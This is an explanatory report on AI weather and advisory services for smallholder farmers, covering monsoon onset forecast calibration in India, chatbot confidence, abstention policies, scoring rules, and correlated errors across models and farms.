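NeuralGCM produces 30 forecasts at a time. If 24 of them predict the monsoon will arrive next week, the raw probability is 80%. Masiwal and colleagues found that all the models that produced such sets of forecasts were overconfident about onset. One likely reason is that forecasts from the same model share its flaws, so they agree more than they should.

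Aitken and colleagues didn't send farmers these raw probabilities. They combined both models' rainfall predictions with historical onset dates, and fitted the combination to past seasons so that its probabilities matched what had happened. The blended forecasts were well calibrated for 1965 to 1978 and for 2000 to 2024, where each year's forecasts were fitted on the other years.

The historical part of the blend changes as the season goes on. In one area of central India, the historical record gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June, because the monsoon has usually arrived by then. If it hasn't, the chance rises to 42%. Farmers can see that the rains haven't started, so Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should beat the updated figure before anyone sends it out. The AI models alone did not beat it beyond one week ahead.

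The blend passed, but its advantage was modest. Its Brier score for the coming week was about 15% better than that of the updated historical record. Over all four weeks, it was 5% to 10% better than the ordinary historical record, an easier standard. Some of the advantage may have come from the AI models having trained on many of the test years. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small.

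### The dry pause of 2025

The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May 2025, eight days early. By 29 May it had stalled, and it did not move north again for more than two weeks. A farmer in central India who heard the news could easily have sown too soon.

Both AI models, starting from the weather on 20 May, forecast heavy rain in the south in late May, then almost three weeks of dry weather across much of central India. Over the season, the blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the ordinary historical record. The margin was large mostly because the historical record performed poorly in an unusual year, while the blend was about as accurate as usual. The test was fair because the team publicly archived its forecasts as it made them, but it covered only one season, in which a single pause in the rains affected much of the country.

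The forecasts went by text message, in five languages, to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Meteorologists reviewed them twice a week. *Forecast Issued* explains that each message named the two-week period when onset was most likely, or a single week if its probability was above 65%. Aitken and colleagues themselves warn against leaving out information that some farmers could use, as these messages did, but five separate probabilities would be hard to explain in a text message.

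Each forecast covered a square about 200 km across. The team avoided areas where onset dates differed widely within a square, but a forecast that was calibrated for the whole square could still be wrong for a village at its edge.

Some messages were also late. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts, the monsoon had arrived, by the project's own definition, before the first message went out. In five others, one message went out one to three days after onset. The messages continued because IMD, which uses a different definition, hadn't yet declared onset there. Aitken and colleagues exclude these late forecasts from their scores. That is reasonable for judging the model, but an evaluator of the whole service should count them, because farmers received them.

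### What the 31–52% figure measures

In telephone surveys after the forecasts, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly when to prepare land or sow. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* reports that the surveys covered 7,275 randomly selected farmers in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar. All were registered for a cash benefit for landholding farmers, so the results may not apply to tenants who own no land.

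The figures come from farmers' own reports and have no comparison group. Some farmers would have changed their plans anyway after watching the sky or talking to a neighbour. Precision Development also ran an experimental survey of 2,058 farmers in 118 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in Odisha. The forecasts had gone to 57 blocks in the state, so such a survey could compare farmers who received them with farmers who didn't.

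Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are better evidence of a forecast's value than one season's profits. A farmer may sensibly prepare for an 80% chance of flood and then see no flood, so her profits would make a good forecast look bad. If she changes her plans, she presumably expects to gain. But this argument holds only if the forecast is calibrated and includes what she already knows. The farmer who sowed early because of an overconfident 80% forecast also changed her plans, and she lost $10 on average. The 31–52% figure is therefore evidence that farmers relied on the forecasts, but the case that they benefited also depends on the blend's calibration record.

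Michael Kremer, an economist who helped lead the project, says the forecasts probably earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent, according to an announcement from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. The announcement doesn't show the calculation. A high ratio is plausible because text messages are cheap. If each farmer's messages cost two cents (an invented figure), an average gain of $2 per farmer would equal $100 for each dollar spent.

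The institute also quotes Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who switched to more lucrative crops because of the forecast. The forecast proved accurate, and he said he would rely on such forecasts in future. But one accurate forecast is weak evidence that a service is reliable. If a farmer thinks it equally likely that a service's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time or only 50% of the time, one success should raise her belief in the higher rate only from 50% to 62%. One failure should lower it from 50% to 29%, so a calibrated service could lose many farmers' trust in its first bad year.

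### Overconfident warnings of false onsets

*Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six AI models and the conventional one on false onsets. The models had some skill in the core monsoon zone, and their yes-or-no predictions were good up to ten days ahead but weaker after that. But they were systematically overconfident when they gave a high probability of a false onset.

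This kind of overconfidence is more likely to make farmers miss an opportunity than lose a crop. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the first rains will fail, when the true chance is 35%. The farmer in the sowing example waits, although sowing early would have earned her $5 on average. If the model instead gives an 80% chance when the true chance is 50%, the error costs her nothing, because waiting is the right choice at either probability. Overconfidence changes a decision only if the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the farmer's threshold.

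Gupta and colleagues tested individual models, not the blended forecasts that farmers received in 2025. Their results show that the models need further calibration before anyone uses them for false-onset warnings, but not that the 2025 messages were overconfident.

### The new forecasts of 2026

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched an AI system that issues forecasts every Wednesday, giving probabilities of monsoon onset up to four weeks ahead. The system covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one Union Territory, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. The forecasts are much more detailed than those of 2025, which used 28 squares.

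Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that the government had planned to use in-house technology for 2026, including models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. If it did, the good calibration of the 2025 blend is not evidence about the new system. Forecasting for a single block is also harder than for a large square, because local differences no longer average out.

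The 2026 monsoon was a hard test for the block forecasts. Rainfall was 13% below normal during a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, and India had its first monsoon drought in nine years (Sharma (2026), in *Monsoon-2026*). But there seem to be no published scores yet that compare the forecasts with the rain that fell.

Press coverage concentrated on a different forecast, IMD's prediction that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May. It arrived on 4 June. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss Ashar*, argue that if a forecast for a whole coastline can be nine days off, one farmer's sowing decision has even more room for error. That is a fair warning about local forecasts in general, but the Kerala date is a poor guide to how the block forecasts performed because, as Aitken and colleagues note, onset in Kerala correlates little with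 onset in the rest of the country.

The Kerala forecast had a stated margin of four days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026), so the monsoon arrived five days outside it. Even this miss doesn't prove overconfidence, because a margin that is supposed to hold in nine years out of ten should fail about once a decade. An evaluator would need to check how often the monsoon arrived within the stated margin over many years.

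### Checking a chatbot's confidence

Chatbots seldom give farmers a probability. They express confidence through wording, such as "spray this" or "this may be armyworm". An evaluator can still check their calibration by taking a few hundred questions with known answers and recording how sure the chatbot seems about each one. There are several ways to do this:

- Ask the chatbot for the probability that its answer is right. This is cheap, but the farmer never sees the number.
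- Ask the same question ten times and count how often the advice agrees. A chatbot can repeat the same wrong herbicide ten times, just as 30 forecasts from one weather model can share a flaw.
- Read the answer to farmers and ask how many times out of ten they would expect such advice to be right. This is slower, but it measures the confidence that farmers actually hear.

The evaluator groups the answers by how confident their wording is, and compares how often farmers expect each group to be right with how often agronomists approve it. If farmers expect advice beginning "you should spray" to be right 95% of the time, and agronomists approve 80% of it, the wording is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

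A general disclaimer that answers may be wrong doesn't solve this. It appears on good and bad answers alike, so it can't help a farmer tell a doubtful herbicide recommendation from a routine planting tip. The sesame farmer in Chuzhou didn't notice the disclaimer he was shown. A more useful warning would appear only on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### When an AI advisor should decline or ask back

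When an AI advisor's confidence is too low, it can abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking the farmer for more information. Abstaining prevents some wrong advice but also leaves some farmers without help they could have had.

Suppose farmers ask 1,000 questions. A calibrated advisor is 95% confident in its answers to 600 of them, 75% confident for 300 and 40% confident for 100. A right answer is worth $10 to a farmer. The last two columns show the total value to farmers if each wrong answer costs $15, as it might for routine advice, or $100, as it might for pesticide advice.

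| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Value if an error costs $15 | Value if an error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 835 | 165 | 0 | $5,875 | −$8,150 |
| Decline the 40% group | 795 | 105 | 100 | $6,375 | −$2,550 |
| Decline the 40% and 75% groups | 570 | 30 | 400 | $5,250 | $2,700 |

For routine advice, the best policy is to decline only the least certain questions. For pesticides, the advisor should answer only when it is 95% sure, even though 265 of the 400 farmers it turned away would have got a right answer. The general rule is to answer if the confidence is above:

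cost of an error / (cost of an error + value of a right answer)

This comes to 60% for the routine questions and 91% for the pesticide questions. The rule depends on the advisor's confidence being well calibrated. An advisor that reported 95% confidence for every question would never decline to answer, so the rule would prevent no errors.

Asking a clarifying question can be better than guessing or declining to answer. Suppose the 100 least certain questions are vague messages about yellow leaves. Guessing would give 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, for a net loss of $500 if an error costs $15. If the advisor asks which crop is affected, perhaps 70 farmers reply and 90% of them get a right answer, for a net gain of $525, although the other 30 give up. However, the KrishokChat test showed that language models often guess when they should ask.

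Operators have a reason to keep their systems from declining to answer, because farmers may see this as a fault. In the survey of 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users by 60 Decibels, a woman who had sent a photograph of a diseased avocado complained of being told that avocado wasn't covered. That may have been the right response if the app couldn't diagnose avocado diseases, but also telling her whom to ask would have been more helpful.

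### Scores that reward false precision

Many tests of chatbot answers give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. Developers can then raise a chatbot's score by making it guess every time, since a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average and declining earns none. Subtracting 1.5 points for each wrong answer, which matches the ratio of $15 to $10 above, would bring the average for the same guess down to −0.5 points.

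DG-EVAL has a related weakness. It ignores disclaimers, so it would probably give the same score to "use 120 kg" and "use 120 kg, but check with an agent first". It also gives no credit for explaining that the right dose depends on the soil.

Rewarding precision makes sense because a farmer has to buy a definite number of bags, and an advisor that always answers "it depends" is useless. In the 60 Decibels survey, 13% of FarmerChat users asked for more in-depth responses, and one man said the advice should be "more specific and more precise". But when the evidence supports only a wide range, an advisor that gives a single number hides a risk the farmer may want to know about.

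Evaluators can reward a range for being narrow and penalise it for missing the truth. For a range that should contain the right value 90% of the time, one standard formula is:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the right value

The distance is zero if the right value lies inside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose the best nitrogen rate for a field turns out to be 120 kg per hectare. Four AI advisors would score as follows:

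| Advised range (kg per hectare) | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 to 130 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 86 to 186 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 to 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 400 | 420 |

A narrow range does best if it is right, but a range too wide to be useful does almost as badly as a wrong one. An advisor can still give the farmer a number to act on, such as two bags, along with the range and the main thing that would change the advice, such as manure on the field.

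### How far FarmerChat's users rely on it

Overconfident advice does more damage if farmers don't check it. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports that 99% of the Kenyan users surveyed called FarmerChat's advice trustworthy. The full study shows that 82% called it very trustworthy.

The firm interviewed these users by telephone in July and August 2025. Digital Green supplied a database of people who had used the chatbot at least once since January, and the firm chose users from it at random. Half farmed less than an acre, so many were smallholders, and 72% were men. Because 51% had been to a university or polytechnic, the results are a poor guide to how farmers with little schooling would respond.

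Unlike most surveys, this one compared what farmers did with what the chatbot had told them. Interviewers, who could see each farmer's last three questions but not the answers, asked what the farmer had done as a result. Analysts then compared these actions with the stored answers. About two thirds of the farmers who remembered a question had acted on the reply. Of the 282 actions compared, 39% matched the advice completely, 41% matched partly and 20% didn't match. For example, one farmer bought pesticide after the chatbot had suggested rearing black soldier flies.

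By this measure, only about a quarter of all respondents had fully followed the advice. This could limit the damage from a wrong recommendation, but partly following a correct one can be dangerous, for instance if a farmer buys the recommended pesticide but ignores the dose.

Farmers' confidence doesn't seem to depend much on having tried the advice. Of those who said they had applied all of it, 85% felt much more confident in their farming decisions, compared with 79% of those who said they had applied none. Farmers may gain confidence from understanding a problem better, or they may be being polite to the interviewer, but most of this confidence can't come from seeing the advice work in their own fields. For 61% of users, most or all of the information was new, which would make errors harder to spot.

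Some farmers do check. One man said he confirmed recommendations with his agrovet, a shop that sells farm inputs, before applying them.

High trust is good if the advice is right, so an evaluator needs to know whether farmers follow good advice more often than bad. This is fairly easy to test with the stored answers, because agronomists could grade them without knowing what each farmer did. If farmers had followed 65% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, their reliance would barely depend on the quality of the advice. An operator would then have to prevent errors itself, because farmers wouldn't catch them.

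Warnings can also disappear when farmers pass advice on. Someone who hears only the name of a pesticide from a neighbour cannot tell that the chatbot's answer warned that the advice was uncertain. In the survey, 79% had shared FarmerChat's advice in the past 30 days, typically with five men and four women.

### A Nigerian trial of advice that states the risk

Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, are testing whether farmers would make better decisions if AI advisors told them about risk. Their cluster-randomised trial covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria and randomly assigns whole villages to different versions of the service. Each of the four groups has 60 villages and 420 households, and every farmer can use a chatbot through the messaging app Telegram.

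| Group | What farmers receive |
|---|---|
| Single-figure advice | A fertiliser plan, rainfall forecasts and expected returns, without any mention of how much they could vary |
| Advice with risk | The same, plus how harvests and prices could vary and what that would do to profits |
| Advice with risk and a video | Also a short film about risk and how to ask the chatbot about it |
| Advice with risk and a game | Also a game with real payoffs, in which farmers invest in fertiliser under uncertainty and get encouragement to ask about the odds |

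The comparison group also has a chatbot, so the trial can isolate the effect of stating the risk, but it can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none. The researchers tried to give the game and video groups about the same exposure to the subject, so comparing them should show whether farmers learn more about risk by experiencing it than by watching an explanation.

Chamberlin and colleagues will measure fertiliser spending, trust, satisfaction, yields, profits and whether farmers understand the risks. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no published results yet.

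Average fertiliser spending could be a misleading measure of whether information about risk helps farmers. The information might persuade a farmer whose soil responds poorly to fertiliser to buy less and one whose soil responds well to buy more, leaving the average unchanged even though both made better decisions. Average profits could even fall if cautious farmers chose to give up some income for protection against a bad year. More informative measures would be whether farmers spent less where fertiliser was unlikely to be profitable, and whether fewer of them made a large loss.

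The chatbot could also state the risks incorrectly. If it tells farmers that fertiliser will lose money one year in ten, but the true figure is one year in three, the advice is overconfident even though it mentions risk. The researchers could compare the stated chances with the measured yields and profits, although the trial would need to cover many seasons to test them properly.

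## Correlated errors: when one mistake reaches many farmers

A correlated error affects many farmers together because their advice has a shared cause. Suppose an AI advisor with a million users harms an average of 2% of them per season. It might harm about 20,000 scattered farmers every season, or it might harm nobody for 49 seasons and everybody in the fiftieth. The average is the same, but the second pattern would ruin whole districts at once.

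### A thousand agents and one system

Suppose 1,000 extension agents each advise 1,000 farmers, and each agent has a 2% chance per season of giving all his farmers the same harmful recommendation. If the agents err independently, an average of 20 agents will give harmful advice each season, harming about 20,000 farmers. The number harmed will usually be between 11,000 and 29,000. An AI advisor with a 2% chance per season of giving all million farmers the same harmful recommendation would harm the same number on average, but in any one season it would harm either none of them or all of them.

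Human extension agents also make correlated errors, because many of them learned from the same manual. India's standard guidelines, called Packages of Practices, come from extensive field trials, but *Agri-SAGE* (2026) notes that they can lead to recommendations that don't suit an individual farmer's field. A thousand agents who all recommend the same unsuitable fertiliser rate are not much safer than one chatbot that recommends it.

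Human advice does have some protection against correlated errors. An agent standing in a waterlogged field can see that the manual's advice doesn't suit it. Agents also reach few farmers, which limits the damage from a bad manual as well as the benefit of a good one.

### How much the number of harmed farmers can vary

Let p be the chance that the advice harms a given farmer in a season, N the number of farmers, and ρ (rho) the average correlation between two farmers' outcomes. ρ is 0 if harm to one farmer doesn't change the chance of harm to another, and 1 if either both are harmed or neither is.

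Count each farmer as 1 if the advice harms her and 0 if it doesn't. Each farmer's count has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of farmers has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p)

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. Dividing N by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent farmers who would provide as much information as the N farmers do. For a million farmers and p = 2%, the average is 20,000 whatever the value of ρ, but the standard deviation and the equivalent number of independent farmers depend heavily on ρ.

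| ρ | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 (the 1,000 separate agents) | 4,400 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 14,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 44,000 | 10 |
| 1 (one recommendation for everyone) | 140,000 | 1 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, a million farmers give an evaluator only about as much information as ten independent ones. A season without complaints from a million users is therefore weak evidence of safety, since finding no harm among ten independent farmers would not rule out a harm rate of 26%.

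Two advisory systems with the same p and ρ can harm very different numbers of farmers in a bad season. With p = 2% and ρ = 0.1, the advice might harm 118,000 farmers in about one season in six and nobody in the others, or it might harm about 16,000 in almost every season and 460,000 in one season in a hundred. An evaluator should therefore estimate how many farmers a bad season would harm, as well as the correlation.

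### Why average accuracy can't reveal the problem

The average number of harmed farmers is Np whatever the correlation ρ, so a test that measures only average accuracy can't detect correlation. Suppose two chatbots each score 98% on a test of 1,000 questions. One makes 20 unrelated mistakes, while the other makes all 20 because its translation model reads "paddy" as "money", so it will repeatedly give rice growers wrong answers.

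In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models in some sets all learned from the same records, while those in other sets each learned from separate records of the same kind. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared records were generally more likely to fail the same people.

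Choosing the most accurate model can increase joint failures. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on the card game Hanabi. A mixed group of four Claude models was less accurate than a group of copies of one of them, but its members were less likely to misread a teammate together (7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0%).

Even when the average harm is the same, correlation matters, partly because neighbours insure each other. If one household in a village of 50 loses $150, the other 49 can cover the loss with about $3 each, but if all 50 lose $150, they can't cover each other's losses. However, an operator is more likely to notice 50 ruined fields in one village than 50 spread across 50 villages, and one correction may protect everyone the following season.

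### Where shared mistakes come from

A base model is the general language or image model that developers build a service on. If it has learned something false about a herbicide, every service built on it may repeat the mistake. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes image recognition models, trained on the same large photo collection, that often used green grass in the background to identify cows. A photo diagnosis model could similarly learn to recognise the research plot in its training photos rather than the disease.

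Document libraries can overlap even when developers build them separately. The AIEP teams often used manuals from the same kinds of sources, such as Kenya's agricultural research organisation, KALRO, and the international research network CGIAR. An outdated planting guide could therefore end up in several libraries.

Models from different suppliers can also make the same translation mistake. Collis and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from India's Bhashini, confused "paddy" with "money". A rice grower who distrusted one service and tried another could have met the same mistake.

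If a weather service's forecast for an area is wrong, every farmer it advises there gets the wrong planting date, whatever their crop and however they phrase the question.

A software update can make the advice to every farmer using a service wrong on the same day, even on questions the service had answered to agronomists' approval a week earlier. A thousand extension agents would not all change their advice overnight. Faults can also spread between services that share a supplier. Gooey.ai, a technology company, worked on two of the five AIEP services and reused in one some of what it had developed with Digital Green for the other. This saved a lot of work, but a fault in the reused parts could have affected both services.

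### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

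Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for the options each model tends to pick when it is wrong, and on that basis expected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give the same wrong answer to 38% of the science questions that both missed. They did so on 10 of 14 (71%), although that is a small sample. Both models also tended to repeat these wrong answers when asked again, so a farmer who received an error like this probably couldn't spot it by asking twice.

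Questions about one country's laws may be the closest comparison to questions about pesticide registration. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

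The formula for farmers also works for models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one English sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about as much as two independent models:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges, but these people were labelling sentences and were not extension agents trained from one manual.

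Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. On most question sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between repeated answers from one model and 0.6 between different models. At those correlations, ten answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of ten models is worth 1.6.

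Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. With so few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A farmer whose question every model gets wrong could not get a right answer by switching chatbots.

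Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of the 0.77 comes from scoring the models against the same outcomes rather than from shared mistakes, because Spiro defines the error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). By that measure, two forecasters who always said 50% on the same questions would have perfectly correlated errors.

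### What nobody has measured on farms

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often different farm advisors give the same wrong answer, or of ρ among farmers who use the same advisor. The agronomists' ratings of the AIEP answers come close, but Collis and colleagues report only averages for each model, not whether the models failed on the same questions.

The correlations between models indicate whether switching to another chatbot, or adding one as a check, would catch a mistake. They are also not estimates of ρ in the formula for farmers, because the correlation between two farmers who use the same chatbot depends on how similar their crops, questions and locations are. For example, a faulty service used by a bean grower and a fish farmer could harm only one of them.

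Tests of image models provide some evidence that users don't all get the same wrong answer. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, tested eight models on photographs of crops, pests and weeds. When they presented the answer options in five different orders, each model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it gave the same answer every time on only 27% to 64% of items. Some of these errors are closer to random guesses than to consistent mistakes, which should make them less correlated between farmers. But farmers' questions don't come with a list of options, so the test doesn't show how much answers would vary in practice. Ranario and colleagues have released their items and code, so another team could rerun the models and count how often two models make the same wrong diagnosis.

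### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as neighbouring farms might all plant one crop variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that this can lower the quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens.

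In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each firm would do better using a shared, more accurate ranking, whatever the other uses. But if both use it, the same mistakes affect both firms' choices. Two separate rankings provide more information, so the firms can hire better people on average even though each ranking is less accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the loss from sharing a ranking is limited in a related hiring model and doesn't seem to be a grave risk there.

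Bommasani and colleagues extend the idea to systems that share only some components. Their measure is the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two farm chatbots each get 5% of questions wrong, both should be wrong on 0.25% by chance. If both are wrong on 2%, the ratio is 8, and checking one chatbot's answer against the other's is much less useful than it seems.

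Their results for shared base models were mixed. Language models shared more failures when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small final layer. But among image models, those trained from scratch on the same photographs shared more failures than those built on a common base model. Knowing whether two services use the same base model is therefore not enough to tell whether they will fail alike, so an evaluator has to test them.

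Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics exaggerate the danger of many decision-makers using the same algorithm. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten will be left without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. This argument doesn't apply to farm advice, because the number of farmers who lose crops isn't fixed, and a herbicide that kills one farmer's sesame doesn't save her neighbour's. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a fault is easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in a complicated mixture of many, which also holds for farm advice.

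### When everyone follows good advice

Advice can be correct for each farmer who asks and still harm farmers if they all follow it. Suppose 1,000 farmers each grow 5 tonnes of onions on one plot for a local market. Onions sell for $200 a tonne and cost $600 a plot to grow, so each grower earns $400. A maize farmer earns $250 from a similar plot. A chatbot can truthfully tell her that she would earn $150 more from onions at the current price.

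If every 1% increase in the onion supply lowers the price by 2%, the result depends on how many maize farmers take the advice.

| Farmers who switch to onions | Price per tonne | Change in each switcher's earnings | Change in each existing grower's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $196 | +$130 | −$20 |
| 75 | $170 | $0 | −$150 |
| 200 | $120 | −$250 | −$400 |

The numbers are invented, but any crop with a limited local market has a threshold like this. Existing growers lose money even if they have never used the chatbot. Buyers gain from the lower price, so the region doesn't lose the full amount, but that doesn't help a farmer who bought onion seed on credit. A pilot with ten farmers would show a gain of $130 each and no sign of these losses.

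Dealers and radio programmes can also cause a glut, but the operator of an AI advisor can count its recommendations. An evaluator could ask the advisor which crop to plant on behalf of 1,000 simulated farmers who sell in the same market. If the advisor recommends onions to 700 of them and 30% of those would follow the advice, the operator should expect 210 new onion growers and recalculate the expected price. The operator could then have the advisor stop recommending onions after the first few dozen farmers, or suggest different crops to different farmers.

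Pesticides can stop working for a similar reason. A few insects carry a trait that lets them survive a product. Spraying kills most of the others, so the resistant insects' offspring make up more of the next generation. Suppose one insect in 10,000 is resistant, and each spray kills 95% of the ordinary insects and none of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to ordinary insects then rises 20-fold with each spray.

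| What farmers do | Resistant share after three generations |
|---|---|
| All spray the same product | 44% |
| Half use another product that kills 95% of both kinds | 10% |
| Half don't spray | 0.07% |

This simple model assumes that insects from all the fields mix and that offspring always inherit the trait. It suggests that avoiding unnecessary sprays can matter more than varying the product. If a chatbot recommends spraying whenever a farmer reports a few caterpillars, each farmer may save some maize this season, but together they may lose a useful pesticide.

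Not spraying would also cause some farmers to lose part of their crop so that the pesticide stays effective for everyone else. An advisor could reduce these losses by recommending a spray only when the damage is likely to exceed the price of the spray, and by rotating products between seasons. This would not earn the advisor a higher score on ordinary answer tests, because they score each recommendation separately.

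### An audit for correlated errors

To find the cause of a shared error, an evaluator can repeat a question and change one thing at a time.

| What changes | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|
| Place | If the error occurs only in one area, the weather service, soil map or local guideline may be responsible |
| Wording | If the error disappears, the system may have misunderstood a word |
| Language | If the error disappears in typed English, translation or speech recognition probably caused it |
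| Product | If other services make the same error, they may share a model, document or supplier |
| Version | If the error is new, an update probably introduced it |

The evaluator also needs to know whether errors cluster. Testing this requires a large set of different questions from real farmers, sorted by crop, problem and growing zone. Forty rewordings of one question would make the errors look clustered even if the advisor gave bad advice only on that question.

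Suppose an advisor is tested on 2,000 questions in 50 groups of 40, and one group is about armyworm in lowland maize. The advisor gets 40 answers wrong, or 2%. If the errors fall in 40 different groups, there is no sign of clustering. But if 32 of them are in the armyworm group and the other eight are in eight different groups, the advisor is wrong on 80% of armyworm questions, even though its overall error rate is still 2%.

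To estimate ρ within groups, the evaluator takes every pair of questions from the same group and calculates q, the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong:

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

In the clustered example, both answers are wrong in 496 of 39,000 pairs, so q is 1.27% and ρ is about 0.63. If a million farmers were spread evenly over the 50 groups, and failures in different groups were unrelated, the average correlation over all pairs of farmers would be 0.63 / 50, or about 0.013. If every wrong answer did harm, the standard deviation of the number of farmers harmed would be about 16,000, compared with 140 if errors were independent.

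This estimate misses faults that affect every group at once, such as a bad update, because the audit tests only one version. Running the same questions on earlier versions would help, but a service with five past versions provides only five observations of how often an update goes wrong. The evaluator should report this limitation. The evaluator should also add a worst case for each shared component, such as the number of farmers who would get wrong advice if the Swahili translation failed for a week.

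Evaluators should also retest the worst few groups with new questions to separate bad luck from a real fault. Even if the true error rate were 2% everywhere, at least one of the 50 groups would have three or more errors by chance about nine times in ten. After the retest, the report should give each group's error rate and number of farmers, because an 80% error rate matters more for a staple crop than for a rare one.

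Recording the type of error can reveal further clusters. In *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (2025), experts reviewed farm answers written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Of the incorrect answers, 55.1% were factually wrong and 28.6% stopped before the end. A length limit could cause many of these unfinished answers, and a developer could fix them all by changing one setting. Errors involving outdated or banned chemicals made up 7.3% of the common error patterns. Fixing those requires searching the library for every passage that mentions the product.

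### One shared library or several

Collis and colleagues recommend a common library of checked farming documents that any service could use. The AIEP teams often repeated each other's work when finding and checking sources, and a shared library would let them check each document more thoroughly. But any mistake left after checking would reach every service that used the library.

Suppose five services, each with 200,000 users, answer a common question about a herbicide. If each service uses its own library, each library has a 5% chance of containing a harmful passage, compared with 1% for a better-checked library that all five share.

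| | Average number of farmers who get harmful advice | Chance that all million get it |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate libraries, independent errors | 50,000 | about 1 in 3 million |
| Five separate libraries copied from one manual | 50,000 | 5% |
| One shared, better-checked library | 10,000 | 1% |

If the separate libraries are independent, sharing lowers the average harm but makes a disaster possible. If they already copy the same manual, sharing reduces both the average harm and the risk of disaster. The second case seems closer to reality, because many services use the same research institutes' documents. The case for sharing also depends on somebody paying to keep the library up to date. Collis and colleagues warn that shared digital tools need continuing funding for maintenance, often more than projects have.

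Operators could share the documents and still check the riskiest advice in a way that doesn't depend on them. A second language model is a weak check, since it may well make the same mistake. For a herbicide, looking up the crop in the national pesticide register or asking an agronomist who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer would be more independent.

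## Earlier advice that was wrong for many farmers at once

Long before AI, governments gave whole regions the same farming advice, and some of it was wrong for most of the farmers who received it. These cases give some idea of how such mistakes start, how much damage they do and how long they last. They can't show how often advice goes wrong, because researchers mostly study the failures that somebody noticed.

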